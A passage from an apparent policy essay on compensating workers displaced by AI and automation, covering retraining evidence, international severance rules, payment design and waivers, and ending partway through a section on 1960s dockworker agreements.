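The official records cover everyone in the trial and don't rely on memory, so the lower figure for staff help is more reliable. That figure is still remarkable, because people in that group averaged only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help than those with basic services. They also took more assessments, attended more workshops and were more likely to earn a qualification. The benefits far exceeded the cost on either measure.

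The result for training is much less informative. Half the people with access to training money enrolled in a course, but so did 41% of those without it, who paid themselves or found other funding. If a course raised a trainee's earnings by $5,000 over the three years, nine extra trainees in every hundred people would raise average earnings by $450, or less than 1%, which the trial could not have detected. Wilson (2019) wrote *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA* for a group that campaigns for vocational training, but he was right to stress that the study settles nothing about such training.

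Mathematica's report found that about one trainee in five left early, and only about two in five of those who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it. Many participants also had bigger problems than the claims handler. A quarter hadn't worked in the previous five years.

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, who did the Pennsylvania research on lost earnings, studied people more like her. They followed displaced workers in Washington State who had held stable jobs, and estimated in 2005 that a year of community college raised later earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Technical and mathematical courses accounted for most of the gain. However, the workers chose whether to enroll, and those who did may have been unusually determined.

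### Two verdicts on Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was a US programme for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. It paid for training and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. Two careful evaluations reached opposite conclusions about it.

Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012), in *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants earned much less at first, because many were studying. In the fourth year, they were almost as likely to be employed as the comparison group but still earned about $3,300 less. A companion study estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant. The Heritage Foundation cited the evaluation in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* to argue that Congress should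 let the programme expire. The programme closed to newly displaced workers in July 2022.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) compares workers whose cases went to different government investigators. The investigators decided who qualified by determining whether imports had caused each group of job losses, and some approved far more cases than others. Groups were assigned to investigators almost at random, so the workers differed mainly in which investigator they got. Those with approval gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years, by which time their yearly advantage had disappeared.

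Hyman followed people for longer, but that explains only part of the disagreement, since his trainees were ahead well before the tenth year. The comparison groups probably matter more. Two people of the same age, trade and past pay can have very different prospects if one worked in an industry that was moving abroad and the other was between jobs in a healthy one. Matching can miss that difference, which would make TAA look worse than it was. Many participants in the 2012 evaluation also finished their courses during the financial crisis. Hyman's comparison is more convincing, though it strictly applies only to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator could change the outcome.

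Workers also had to wait for a decision before TAA could help them. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), which draws on the programme for ideas about AI, makes speed one of its main principles. An employer can act faster than any government programme because it is the first to know who will lose a job.

### Courses built around particular employers

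Sectoral programmes train people for jobs that employers in one industry are trying to fill. Per Scholas in New York, for example, prepares people for work in IT support. It asks employers what they need, screens applicants, teaches technical, interview and workplace skills, and stays in touch with graduates after they start work.

Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg reviewed randomised trials of sectoral employment programmes in "Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?" (2022). Earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training. Much of the gain came from people working in better-paid occupations and industries, rather than just from more people working. Results varied between providers. In one trial of four providers, Per Scholas produced the largest gain and another had no clear effect on earnings.

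These courses likely did better than public training partly because their link with employers meant trainees learned skills that somebody nearby wanted to pay for. Screening applicants likely helped too. Researchers drew lots only among applicants who had passed the screening, so the comparison is fair, but it can't show what the courses would do for people the providers turned away. The trainees were also mostly low-paid, and someone who used to earn 20,000 a year can gain 20% far more easily than the claims handler can get back to 48,000.

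### Sweden's job security councils

Swedish employers don't have to arrange any of this themselves, because under collective agreements they pay into job security councils that employers' associations and unions run together. TRR, the council for white-collar staff in private companies, dates from 1974. The usual contribution has been about 0.3% of payroll. On the claims handler's pay, that comes to 144 a year, or about 1,700 over her 12 years.

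When a company decides to make workers redundant, it notifies its council, and each worker who qualifies gets an adviser, whom she can start seeing during her notice period. The adviser helps her decide what work to look for, introduces her to employers and can arrange a short course or support for starting a business. The council helps even if her employer has gone bankrupt and could not provide this help itself.

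In 2022 Sweden added a public grant for mid-career study. It is open to people aged 27 to 62 who have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years, whether or not they have lost their jobs. It replaces 80% of pay, up to a ceiling, for as long as 44 weeks of full-time study, and a council can top it up for higher earners. The course has to improve the person's job prospects, and the council gives an opinion on whether it will. The claims handler could therefore retrain as soon as she heard about the program, without waiting to be given notice. Slow decisions undermined the scheme at first, because people had to commit to courses before they knew whether they would get the money.

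The OECD reported in 2015 that about 85% of displaced Swedes found work within a year, one of the highest rates among its members. The economist Josefine Andersson found little sign that the councils were responsible for this. She compared dismissed manual workers who had just enough service to qualify for a council's help with others who fell just short. The help did not reduce unemployment or raise incomes, although people who qualified stayed longer in their next job.

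Her result applies to people with about a year's service, who tend to lose least from displacement. It may also reflect conditions in Sweden more than the value of advisers, since the workers who missed out could still use a good public employment service. An American employer shouldn't conclude from it that advice is useless.

### India's re-skilling fund

India's Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, requires an employer to pay 15 days' wages into a re-skilling fund for each worker it retrenches (dismisses on grounds other than misconduct). The fund must credit the same amount to the worker's account within 45 days. This payment is in addition to the compensation the employer owes for the dismissal.

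Despite its name, the fund doesn't provide training, and workers don't have to spend the money on it. The claims handler would get about 2,000, enough for a short course's fees but only two weeks' living costs while she took it. Someone with 25 years in the same trade gets no more than someone with two, though the first will probably find it harder to start again.

The worker gets the money quickly, and nobody can push her into a useless course, which are advantages over many training schemes. But if the fund only passes on each payment, employers might as well pay workers directly. A fund could do more by pooling the contributions, as the Swedish councils do, to hire advisers and negotiate with employers that have vacancies.

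### Nokia's Bridge programme

The Finnish company Nokia once sold about half the world's smartphones. In 2008, after a year of record profits, it closed a factory in Bochum, Germany. Mayor, in *Ethics and automation*, describes how workers arrived to find the gates locked, and how the protests and boycotts that followed hurt Nokia's sales. When competition from the iPhone and Android forced much larger cuts in 2011, the board approved a programme called Bridge. It worked roughly like this:

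1. Nokia told people months ahead. Nokia (2011) promised that all affected staff could stay on the payroll for the rest of that year, and gave those affected in 2012 a two-month grace period.
2. Each person chose a route: another job at Nokia, a job elsewhere, a new business or training. People could also propose something of their own.
3. Nokia provided career coaches and held job fairs, to which it even invited competitors.
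4. Anyone starting a business could apply for a grant of €10,000 to €25,000. A local team judged the business plan. Up to four founders of the same company could each receive a grant if they promised to work in it full-time for a year. Nokia took no share of the company.

Nokia has never published the full cost. The BBC's *The upside to being let go by Nokia* quotes it as "in the tens of millions of euros". If the total was €50 million, Nokia spent about €2,800 on each of the 18,000 people covered, which is less than three weeks' income for its Finnish staff. Severance pay was separate and cost far more.

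By Nokia's count, participants founded about 1,000 companies, and 60% knew their next step on the day they left. The programme also kept people working while their sites wound down. Future Skills Centre's *Nokia's bridge program* reports that a third of Nokia's phone sales in 2011 and 2012 came from new products that those sites had developed and made. Nokia therefore had a commercial reason to treat these workers well, which the insurer largely lacks.

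The 60% figure has no comparison group, and many of those people would have found something without Bridge. *The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* (Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues, 2024) matches displaced Nokia workers in Finland with people of similar age, education and service who lost jobs at other firms in the same places at the same time. Three years later, the former Nokia workers were five percentage points more likely to be unemployed than their matches. Relative to their matches, those who left after Bridge began did no better on unemployment or income than those who left before it.

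That is disappointing, but it doesn't prove that Bridge was useless. Nokia's largest cuts came in 2011 and 2012, so the people who could use Bridge were competing with thousands of former colleagues for jobs in the same few cities. People who left earlier had less competition, so Bridge could have helped just enough to offset the worse job market.

The evidence on new businesses is better. Before Bridge began, the share of Nokia's graduates who started a company was 3.5 percentage points higher than among similar workers from other firms. Afterwards the gap was 5.4 points, though the estimate of the increase is imprecise. Their companies were somewhat less likely to survive, but after eight years the survivors were about as large and productive as other Finnish start-ups of the same age. ETLA's *Ex-Nokians Eagerly Became Entrepreneurs and Business Angels* (2025) found that their revenue grew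 16% faster than a control group's. Grants of this kind suit engineers with an idea for a product. Nokia's less educated workers were no more likely than others to start a business, and the claims handler might not want to.

### If a program takes the next job too

Training has always required guessing which skills employers will want. AI makes this harder because it can affect many occupations at once. Per Scholas got its good results by preparing people for IT support, and chatbots can now do a fair amount of that work. Anthropic (2026) accepts that retraining may fail to restore full employment if AI becomes a general substitute for human labour. Anthropic sells AI models to businesses and has an interest in reassuring people about them, so it has little reason to exaggerate this risk.

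Whether a course is still worthwhile depends on how long its benefits are likely to last. Suppose a year at college would raise the claims handler's pay by g a year. Each year there is a chance p that a program takes over the new job and wipes out the gain. If she has n years left to work and discounts later income at a rate r, the course is worth

Value = g × Σ (t = 0 to n−1) [(1 − p) / (1 + r)]^t

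Assume that without the course she would earn 36,000 a year, a quarter less than before, and that the course would add 10%, or 3,600. That is a little below the Washington estimate for women. She would spend nine months studying and lose 27,000 in pay. With fees of 5,000, the total cost is 32,000. At the 5% discount rate used earlier:

| Her situation | Value of the higher pay | Value minus cost |
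|---|---|---|
| 20 years left, new job safe | 47,000 | +15,000 |
| 20 years left, 5% yearly risk | 33,000 | +1,000 |
| 20 years left, 10% yearly risk | 24,000 | −8,000 |
| 5 years left, new job safe | 16,000 | −16,000 |

The objection is therefore strong against long courses, because a yearly risk of 5% would remove nearly all the benefit and nobody can estimate the real risk with much confidence. It is weaker against short courses. Six weeks of training with fees of 2,000 would cost her a total of about 6,200. Even if the training raised her pay by only 5%, it would pay for itself in under five years at a yearly risk of 10%.

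Age matters mainly because older workers have fewer years left to benefit from retraining. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that displaced workers over 35 gained almost as much per year from college as younger ones did. Employers are wrong to assume that a 55-year-old can't learn, though a nine-month course may waste a 61-year-old's time.

### When money is better, and how to recognise a gesture

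Someone close to retirement will usually do better with cash, or with wage insurance, which makes up part of the gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. So will someone who already has a job offer, or who has skills still in demand and only needs time to look. A parent who can't attend evening classes gets nothing if the employer offers only those. The insurer could let her choose between a course and its cost in cash, after she has talked to an adviser who earns nothing from either decision.

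For the claims handler, with about 20 years left to work, the evidence favours paying for a good adviser straight away and then for a short course tied to a real vacancy. A longer course makes sense if it teaches a technical skill that several kinds of employer want. The insurer could pay for the whole nine months, including her lost wages, out of its first year's savings of 33,600.

Before the insurer pays a training provider, it should ask how many of every hundred people who started the course had a job in that occupation a year later. A college that advertises 90% placement may be leaving out people who dropped out, or counting jobs of any kind. If the share is below the two in five in Mathematica's study, the insurer should look elsewhere. It should give equal weight to graduates' pay, because the college may count someone earning 2,600 a month as a success, while the claims handler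 would be earning 35% less than before at that wage.

The easiest thing to check about a retraining offer is whether workers have time to use it. A nine-month course is no use to someone whose pay stops after eight weeks, and a worker who still has a full caseload can't study during her notice period. Low take-up is also a warning that the terms may be too restrictive. If an employer announces 10,000 per worker for retraining, but only one worker in ten can use it, the offer is worth an average of 1,000 per worker.

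## Setting severance pay

An employer that has no other job to offer and can pay for only a short training course can still give the worker money. Lawmakers and employers usually set the amount as a number of days, weeks or months of pay for each year of service. They seldom explain what the money is for, although the right amount depends on its purpose.

### What the payment is for

If severance compensates the worker for what she loses, the claims handler should get her expected loss of about 62,000, or 15.5 months' pay. Her 12 years with the insurer matter only because people with long service tend to lose more.

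Severance may instead repay wages that the employer held back. In the earlier example of an implicit contract, the insurer still owes her 28,800, even if she finds a better job the next day. But this debt peaks at 36,000 after ten years and disappears after 20, when the insurer has repaid everything. If deferred wages are the only reason for severance, a formula that pays more for every year of service gives too much to people close to retirement.

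The money could also support her while she looks for work. If she needs six months to find a job and unemployment benefits replace 40% of her pay, she would be 14,400 short. A colleague on the same pay who joined two years ago would need just as much if the search took as long.

An employer's savings from replacing a worker are a better guide to how much severance it can afford than to how much it owes. Some people think severance should give workers a share of what the employer gains. Half of the insurer's savings over two years is 33,600, but the principle of sharing gains doesn't determine the fraction or the period. A worker would also get almost nothing if the program that replaced her saved barely more than it cost, however much she lost.

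Many employers, especially in the United States, pay severance only to workers who sign a waiver promising not to sue. The employer is then buying the worker's legal claims. If the claims handler had a one-in-four chance of winning a year's pay in court, her claim would be worth 12,000 before legal costs. Her claim would be worth very little if the insurer had obeyed the law.

| Purpose | Amount for the claims handler | Months of pay |
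|---|---|---|
| Compensation for her expected loss | 62,000 | 15.5 |
| Half of two years' savings | 33,600 | 8.4 |
| Deferred wages | 28,800 | 7.2 |
| Support during a six-month search | 14,400 | 3.6 |
| Price of a waiver, with a one-in-four chance of winning | 12,000 | 3.0 |

A worker's expected loss already includes her deferred wages and the months without work. Payment for a waiver is separate, because she gives up her legal claims in exchange for it. An employer that owes her money for her loss, but pays it only if she signs the waiver, is using one payment to cover both.

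The main severance payment is best set as compensation for the harm of losing the job, since that harm is the chief reason to pay a worker anything beyond what the contract requires. If the employer held back part of the worker's wages to pay later, the payment should at least equal that amount.

### What the law would give the claims handler

US federal law doesn't require severance pay, but a few states do, including New Jersey. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning certain plant closings, transfers, and mass layoffs* entitles workers in a large layoff to a week's pay for each full year of service. Workers who get less than the required notice, normally 90 days, receive four more weeks' pay. With proper notice, the claims handler would get 12 weeks' pay, about $11,100.

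The New Jersey rule applies only when an employer ends at least 50 jobs within 30 days, so six dismissals wouldn't trigger it. But jobs at all the employer's sites in the state count toward the 50, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *New Jersey's Mini-WARN Act Amendments, Including Mandatory Severance, Now in Effect*. If the insurer replaced a few people in each of its New Jersey offices, it could reach 50 without closing any of them.

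British redundancy pay depends on age as well as length of service, according to *Redundancy pay*, a guide from Acas, the public body that advises on disputes at work. An employee with at least two years' service gets a week's pay for each full year worked between the ages of 22 and 40, and a week and a half's pay for each full year from 41. The claims handler started at 33, so she gets eight weeks' pay for her first eight years and six for the next four, or 14 weeks' pay. However, weekly pay above £751 doesn't count. If she earned her 4,000 a month in pounds, she would be on £923 a week, and the limit would reduce her payment from about £12,900 to £10,514.

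Spain requires 20 days' pay for each year of service, up to 12 months' pay, when an employer has a valid economic or technical reason for the dismissal. According to a manual by the legal services company Legálitas, the employer must pay this when it gives the worker notice. The claims handler would get 240 days' pay, about 31,600. If a judge found the dismissal unfair, the rate would generally be 33 days' pay for each year, and she would get about 52,100.

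German law gives workers a right to half a month's pay per year of service in only one situation, though people often speak of it as a general right. According to the text published by the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency, the employer must dismiss the worker for urgent operational reasons and offer the payment in the dismissal letter, and the worker must let the three-week deadline for going to court pass without suing. The claims handler would get 24,000, essentially in exchange for giving up her right to sue. Negotiators use the same rate as a starting point for settlements, and a worker with a strong case can ask for more.

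China's Labor Contract Law sets severance at a month's pay per year of service, with limits for people who earn more than three times the local average. The claims handler would get 48,000, or double that if the dismissal was unlawful. The doubled figure is more relevant to her because, after Zhou's case in Hangzhou, the insurer would probably struggle to justify dismissing her individually. She could instead ask for her job back.

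India's Industrial Relations Code requires 15 days' average pay for each completed year of service. That gives the claims handler about 24,000, in addition to the 2,000 or so that the employer pays into the re-skilling fund.

| Rule | Months of pay | Amount | Share of her expected loss | Share of the insurer's first-year saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Britain | 2.6 | 10,500 | 17% | 31% |
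| New Jersey, if the law applies | 2.8 | 11,100 | 18% | 33% |
| Germany, if the employer offers it | 6.0 | 24,000 | 39% | 71% |
| India, without the re-skilling fund | 6.0 | 24,000 | 39% | 71% |
| Spain, fair dismissal | 7.9 | 31,600 | 51% | 94% |
| China, lawful dismissal | 12.0 | 48,000 | 77% | 143% |
| China, unlawful dismissal | 24.0 | 96,000 | 155% | 286% |

None of these rules covers her expected loss if the dismissal is lawful. The shares are rough because the 62,000 figure comes from American earnings records, and workers elsewhere may lose more or less. She would also be helped by notice pay and unemployment benefits, which vary between countries at least as much as severance does.

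The insurer would recover the British payment in under four months and the Spanish one in just under a year. Payments of this size may delay a worker's replacement but will rarely prevent it. The insurer would need almost three years to recover the doubled Chinese payment, long enough that it would try harder to find another job she could do.

### Whether lower wages cancel out severance pay

Workers may pay for mandatory severance themselves. Lazear (1990), in *Job Security Provisions and Employment*, is the standard reference for this argument, which works as follows:

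1. A new law requires the insurer to pay 24,000 to anyone it dismisses.
2. The insurer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it will dismiss the person it is about to hire. The law therefore adds an expected 4,800 to the cost of hiring her.
3. It offers her 4,800 less in wages over her time there. In the purest version, she pays the insurer a fee when she starts.
4. She accepts, because the severance she can expect to receive is also worth 4,800.

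In general, if S is the payment and p is the chance of having to make it, wages fall by p × S. The insurer's total cost doesn't change, so it hires as many people as before.

The law needn't affect departures either. Suppose keeping a worker would cost the insurer 10,000 more than her work is worth, and she would lose 5,000 by moving to another job. The insurer won't pay 24,000 to dismiss her, but both gain if she agrees to leave for 7,500. If people can bargain freely, they will reach that deal whatever the law requires.

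The argument holds only if the worker can live on the lower wage or borrow to pay the fee, which is difficult for someone in a first job. She also has to trust the employer not to go bankrupt or invent a charge of misconduct when the payment is due. Even if she is willing, a minimum wage or a union pay scale may prevent the employer from offering a lower wage.

If Parliament or Congress raised severance pay tomorrow, the claims handler would benefit without having accepted lower wages in exchange, because she and the insurer agreed her pay years ago. The same is true if the insurer chooses to pay her more severance than the law requires. It can offer future recruits lower wages, but it can't recover the money from her.

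Severance can still be worthwhile when wages adjust to offset it. A worker with a one-in-five chance of being laid off who gives up 4,800 in wages for 24,000 in severance has bought insurance at a fair price. In an earlier chapter, *Pensions as Severance Pay* (1983), Lazear called severance harmful when wages equal the value of the work and workers don't mind risk. If either condition fails, he thought it belonged in a well-designed pay scheme. Most people with a mortgage do mind risk. Workers whose late-career pay exceeds the value of their work have a reason to stay even when they would be more useful elsewhere, and severance can make leaving worthwhile.

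Lazear found in European data that severance requirements appeared to reduce employment. People with jobs were more likely to keep them, and new workers were less likely to be hired. Neither effect should have appeared if wages had fully adjusted, so the finding is evidence that they had not. Later comparisons between countries found some evidence that severance requirements are linked to higher unemployment, but little evidence that they are linked to lower employment.

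A 1990 Italian reform provides a closer test. It made unfair dismissal more expensive for firms with fewer than 15 employees. In "Who Pays for It?" (2013), Marco Leonardi and Giovanni Pica found that people who changed jobs around that time started on lower wages, while existing employees' pay didn't fall. A union that negotiates better severance for its present members should therefore expect future recruits to pay for part of it through lower wages.

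### What two months' pay did in Austria

Employers sometimes justify severance as a way to help workers find a better next job, since the money lets them turn down poor offers and wait. Austria's old severance law allowed economists to test this. Until 2003, employers owed two months' pay to workers they laid off after at least three years' service, and nothing to those with less. Economists could therefore compare people laid off after 35 months with people laid off after 37, who were otherwise much alike.

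David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber used this cutoff in "Cash-on-Hand and Competing Models of Intertemporal Behavior" (2007), with data on more than half a million people who had lost jobs. Those who received the payment found work at a rate 8% to 12% lower than those who didn't. Someone who would otherwise have searched for 20 weeks would search for about two weeks longer. Yet the extra time had little or no effect on the quality of their next job, including its pay.

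People kept the whole payment even if they found work the next day, so it didn't reward them for staying unemployed. Two months' pay is also small compared with lifetime earnings, so it should hardly change the plans of somebody with savings or easy credit. The likely explanation is that many people without the payment took jobs quickly because they were running out of money. Basten, Fagereng and Telle (2011), in *Cash-on-Hand and the Duration of Job Search*, interpreted Norwegian results the same way, although Norway has generous unemployment benefits and one of the most equal distributions of wealth in the OECD.

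The Austrian result undermines the claim that severance pays for itself through better jobs. Severance is still useful as compensation, because two more weeks of looking for work without fear of missing the rent are worth something even if the next salary is no higher. Employers also have some reason to favour notice over cash, since the longer notice in Sweden did lead to better-paid jobs. But the Austrian study compared people with one to five years' service, and those with 12 years may use the time differently.

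Severance pay can also help people take jobs that are further away. *Mitigating Mobility Frictions* (Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer, 2026) uses the same Austrian cutoff to measure how far workers went for their next job, based on driving distances and moves between provinces. The payment increased mobility by about 8% to 12%. The average distance between old and new employers was 56 kilometres, so a 10% increase would be under six kilometres. The effect was larger for low-wage workers and in regions with high unemployment, where searching a wider area matters most.

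### A flat sum or a payment for each year

A formula based on length of service is easy to apply and leaves little room for favouritism. It also fits the arguments that severance pay is deferred wages and that workers have a kind of property in their jobs. But length of service is a crude measure of what workers lose. In Davis and von Wachter's data, men with at least six years' service lost only slightly more than the wider group with at least three, yet a formula of one month's pay per year of service gives someone with 12 years four times as much as someone with three.

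Under formulas like this, a few days' service can also make a large difference to what a worker is owed. An Austrian employer could once save two months' pay by dismissing a worker just before her third anniversary, and a British employer can still avoid redundancy pay by dismissing a worker before her second. But if a British employer pays someone to leave at once instead of working out her notice, it must still count the statutory notice period as service. In an example from Acas, this raises a worker's service from 8 years and 11 months to 9 years and 1 month, which adds a year to the calculation.

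A flat minimum plus an amount for each year of service is a better compromise. If everyone got three months' pay plus half a month's pay per year, the claims handler would get nine months' pay, or 36,000, and a colleague with one year of service would get three and a half months'. The insurer would recover the claims handler's payment in 13 months. Block used a formula of this kind, with a minimum of 20 weeks. An employer could add more for workers over 50, as the British formula partly does for those over 41. In some countries, it would have to justify basing severance on age.

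### A lump sum or instalments

People who receive a lump sum when they lose a job don't always make it last. In *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*, Gerard and Naritomi found that Brazilian workers who received severance increased their spending by 35% at layoff, but later spent 14% less than before the layoff.

An experiment in Ethiopia compared the two methods. Hensel, Abebe and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Consequences of Job Loss in Lower-Income Countries*, followed 1,410 garment workers who lost their jobs after the United States raised tariffs. All received the severance required by law, worth two or three months' wages. The researchers gave some, chosen at random, additional money in a single payment, and others the same amount in five monthly instalments. Neither group had to stay unemployed to keep the money.

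Over 14 months, the instalments offset about 40% of the fall in spending caused by job loss. The lump sum offset about three-quarters less, because recipients spent much of it early and fewer of them worked. After 14 months, lump-sum recipients were 11 percentage points less likely to have a manufacturing job. The instalments had no lasting effect on employment.

The two effects that seem to favour instalments came from groups of women who wanted different things. The early burst of spending came from women who had asked for monthly payments to help them control their spending. The fall in factory work came from women who had expressed no strong wish for instalments, some of whom used the money to leave the city and go home. These women may not regret doing less factory work, though a government trying to build up a garment industry might.

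The claims handler has a bank account and probably some savings, so results from an Ethiopian factory are a weak guide to what she would do. They do show that people differ in which payment method suits them, and often know which one does. Letting her choose would cost the insurer almost nothing. If she picks instalments, they should continue after she finds work, because otherwise she would lose the remaining payments by taking a job.

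### Health cover and unvested shares

In the United States, losing a job often means losing health insurance. Federal law generally lets people stay on a larger employer's plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay the whole premium, including the part the employer used to pay. If family coverage costs $1,500 a month, an employer that pays for six months of it would add $9,000 to the claims handler's package, which is more than two months' pay. Somebody with a sick child might prefer that to a larger sum in cash. Paying for insurance would be worth far less to workers in a country with public health care.

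Some employees also hold unvested shares, which they receive only if they are still with the company on a certain date. Suppose a company grants an engineer shares worth 40,000, all due after four years, and replaces her after three. Under many share plans she gets nothing. She has done three-quarters of the work the shares were meant to reward, so the company should let her keep 30,000 worth. The shares are a clear case of deferred pay because the amount is in writing, and the company also chooses when she leaves. If it counts them as part of a "generous" severance package, it is mostly giving her pay she had already earned.

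### If the employer becomes insolvent

A promise of severance is worth least when an employer fails, which is also when many people lose their jobs at once. Britain's government-run Redundancy Payments Service pays statutory redundancy pay if an insolvent employer can't, but it doesn't cover anything the company promised beyond that. If the insurer had promised the claims handler £24,000 and then collapsed, she could get £10,514 from the state but would have to claim the remaining £13,486 as one of the company's creditors.

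New Jersey law defines severance as compensation for "back pay and losses", which the worker earns in full when the job ends. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, suggests in *New Jersey Approves Greater Protections For Employee Mass Layoffs* that workers may therefore rank ahead of ordinary creditors in a bankruptcy, as they do for unpaid wages. This priority has a limit, and it doesn't help workers if the company has nothing left.

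Austria adopted a safer method for jobs that began after the start of 2003. Employers pay 1.53% of wages into a fund throughout the worker's employment. She keeps the money if the company fails or if she resigns, whereas under the old law she lost her severance pay by resigning. On the claims handler's salary, the contributions would come to about 8,800 over 12 years, before any investment returns. Under the old law she would have been due four months' pay, or 16,000, but she might never have received it.

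Most employers won't set up a fund for a single round of dismissals, but they can pay the whole sum on the worker's last day or put the money for instalments in a trust that their creditors can't reach. A worker at a struggling company should usually take the lump sum, even if she would prefer a monthly income.

### Signing away legal claims

Waivers can benefit both sides. The worker gets money without a year in court, and the employer knows what the dismissal will cost. The exchange is fair only if she knows what she is giving up and receives something for it beyond what the employer already owes her. New Jersey requires the second condition. An employer there can't make the mandatory severance depend on a waiver, so it has to offer extra money to get one. A worker can't give up the mandatory severance unless a court or the state's labour commissioner approves.

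The price of a waiver should change when the law does. Britain currently caps the main compensation for unfair dismissal at a year's pay or £123,543, whichever is lower. Gateley's *Changes afoot for employment tribunal awards and statutory payments* notes that the Employment Rights Act 2025 is set to remove that cap on 1 January 2027. The most the claims handler could win for lost earnings would then rise from £48,000 to her whole loss, perhaps £62,000, and a one-in-four chance of winning would be worth £15,500 instead of £12,000. Her claim may be worth less than this, because tribunals reduce awards if a fair employer would have dismissed the worker anyway. Still, anyone asked to sign a waiver in the last weeks of 2026 should find out which rule would apply.

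A short deadline is the easiest warning sign to spot. American federal law gives workers aged 40 or over at least 21 days to consider an offer that requires them to waive age discrimination claims, or 45 days if the offer is part of a group programme. They then have seven days after signing to change their minds. In a group programme, the employer must also disclose the job titles and ages of the workers it chose and those it kept. The claims handler would have 45 days if the insurer made the same offer to all six people. A 32-year-old colleague has no such right, and an employer that gives her until Friday is relying on her not to see a lawyer. The insurer would lose nothing by giving them both 45 days.

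Workers should also check what the advertised figure includes. An offer of "six months' pay" may include three months' notice pay that the employer owes anyway, plus pay for unused holiday. It may be based on basic salary and leave out regular commission. It may also require repayment if the worker joins a competitor. A claims handler's most likely next employer is another insurer, so that condition could cost them more than the payment is worth.

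The largest gap in many severance schemes is that they exclude people who aren't employees. British redundancy pay is for employees, and Acas warns that agency workers, casual workers and people on zero-hours contracts are unlikely to qualify. An agency worker who has handled claims at an insurer for 12 years could lose as much as an employee doing the same job when a program replaces them both, yet get nothing. Although the agency employs her, the insurer chose that arrangement and will save money by replacing her. It could pay her on the same scale as its employees for the years she worked there, through the agency if necessary. An employer has a particularly weak excuse for refusing if it moved its staff onto contractor terms shortly before buying the program.

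## Paying people after their work is no longer needed

Severance pay is a fixed amount that runs out. A more demanding duty would require the insurer to keep paying the claims handler month after month, even though a program now does her former work. A few American industries promised something close to this in the twentieth century, and in 2026 the head of a large AI company suggested that rich companies might one day do it more widely.

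An ordinary insurer would lose money if it replaced a claims handler with a program and kept paying her full salary. Her salary is 4,000 a month and the program costs 1,200, so the insurer would spend 5,200 a month instead of 4,000. Replacing her saves 2,800 a month if the insurer stops paying her, so it can pay her at most that much, or 70% of her salary, before it loses money. Full pay for the 20 years until she retires would cost about 629,000 at the 5% discount rate used earlier. She can expect to lose about a tenth of that, 62,000, because most people in her position find other work.

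The case for paying her indefinitely is therefore much stronger if the company gains from more than eliminating her job, and if she is unlikely to find another.

### Amodei's conditions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks both could become common. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Displaced farm workers could move to factories because machines had taken over only a small part of what people can do, but AI may take over most kinds of mental work at once, including the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones.

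He wrote that companies should find creative ways to reassign staff in the short term. In the long term, he wrote, it "may be feasible" to pay people long after they stop "providing economic value in the traditional sense". This would require the world to have enormous total wealth and many companies to have become far more valuable through higher productivity and the concentration of capital.

This is weaker than a duty, because Amodei said that wealthy individuals "have an obligation" to help with job losses, but only that companies should think about how to take care of their employees. His second condition also leaves many people out. If every insurer buys the same program and competition forces them to cut prices, policyholders get most of the gain and no insurer becomes much richer. Staff at an AI company might then draw salaries for life while the claims handler, who had worked just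 as hard, got nothing. Amodei thinks a problem this large will need government action.

He also wrote that Anthropic was considering several possibilities for its own employees and would share them "in the near future". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, highlighted this promise at the time. More than ten months later, Anthropic appears to have published no plan to keep paying staff whose work has lost its value.

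In its policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic urged companies to decide in advance how they will use the time AI frees up, so that they don't cut jobs by default. It also argued that public benefits should move towards a common minimum when people are out of work for years, because paying them in proportion to their old wages becomes hard to justify. The same objection would apply to an employer that paid a former manager three times as much as a former clerk when neither was working.

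Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in October, in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, that junior staff made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires. By August, AI agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour employees worked. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, while the company tripled in size within a year. Anthropic has also started to build an early-warning system and a process for moving staff between jobs. These measures come closest to the plans Amodei promised, but they cover only his short-term suggestion.

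Two days after that study came out, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, to a fund that might make payments to "specific populations". It gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund could address, but does not mention Anthropic's own staff.

The American precedents suggest that a company growing this fast shouldn't put the question off, even though it easily could. Workers in those cases got the best terms while their employers still needed something from them.

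### Dockworkers on the Pacific coast and in New York

In the 1950s, work rules on the Pacific docks required more men than many jobs needed, and sometimes made them unload and restack cargo that other workers had already stacked. Harry Bridges, who led the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, concluded that the union couldn't keep machines out forever and should sell its consent while employers would still pay for it. The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960 let employers bring in machines and drop the old rules in return for about $5 million a year for five and a half years.

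Much of the money went to men who left. A docker with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 on retiring at 65, or retire at 62 and receive $220 a month until 65, for the same total. The employers also promised not to lay off fully registered men because of the new methods, and to pay them for at least 35 hours a week if machines left them short of work.

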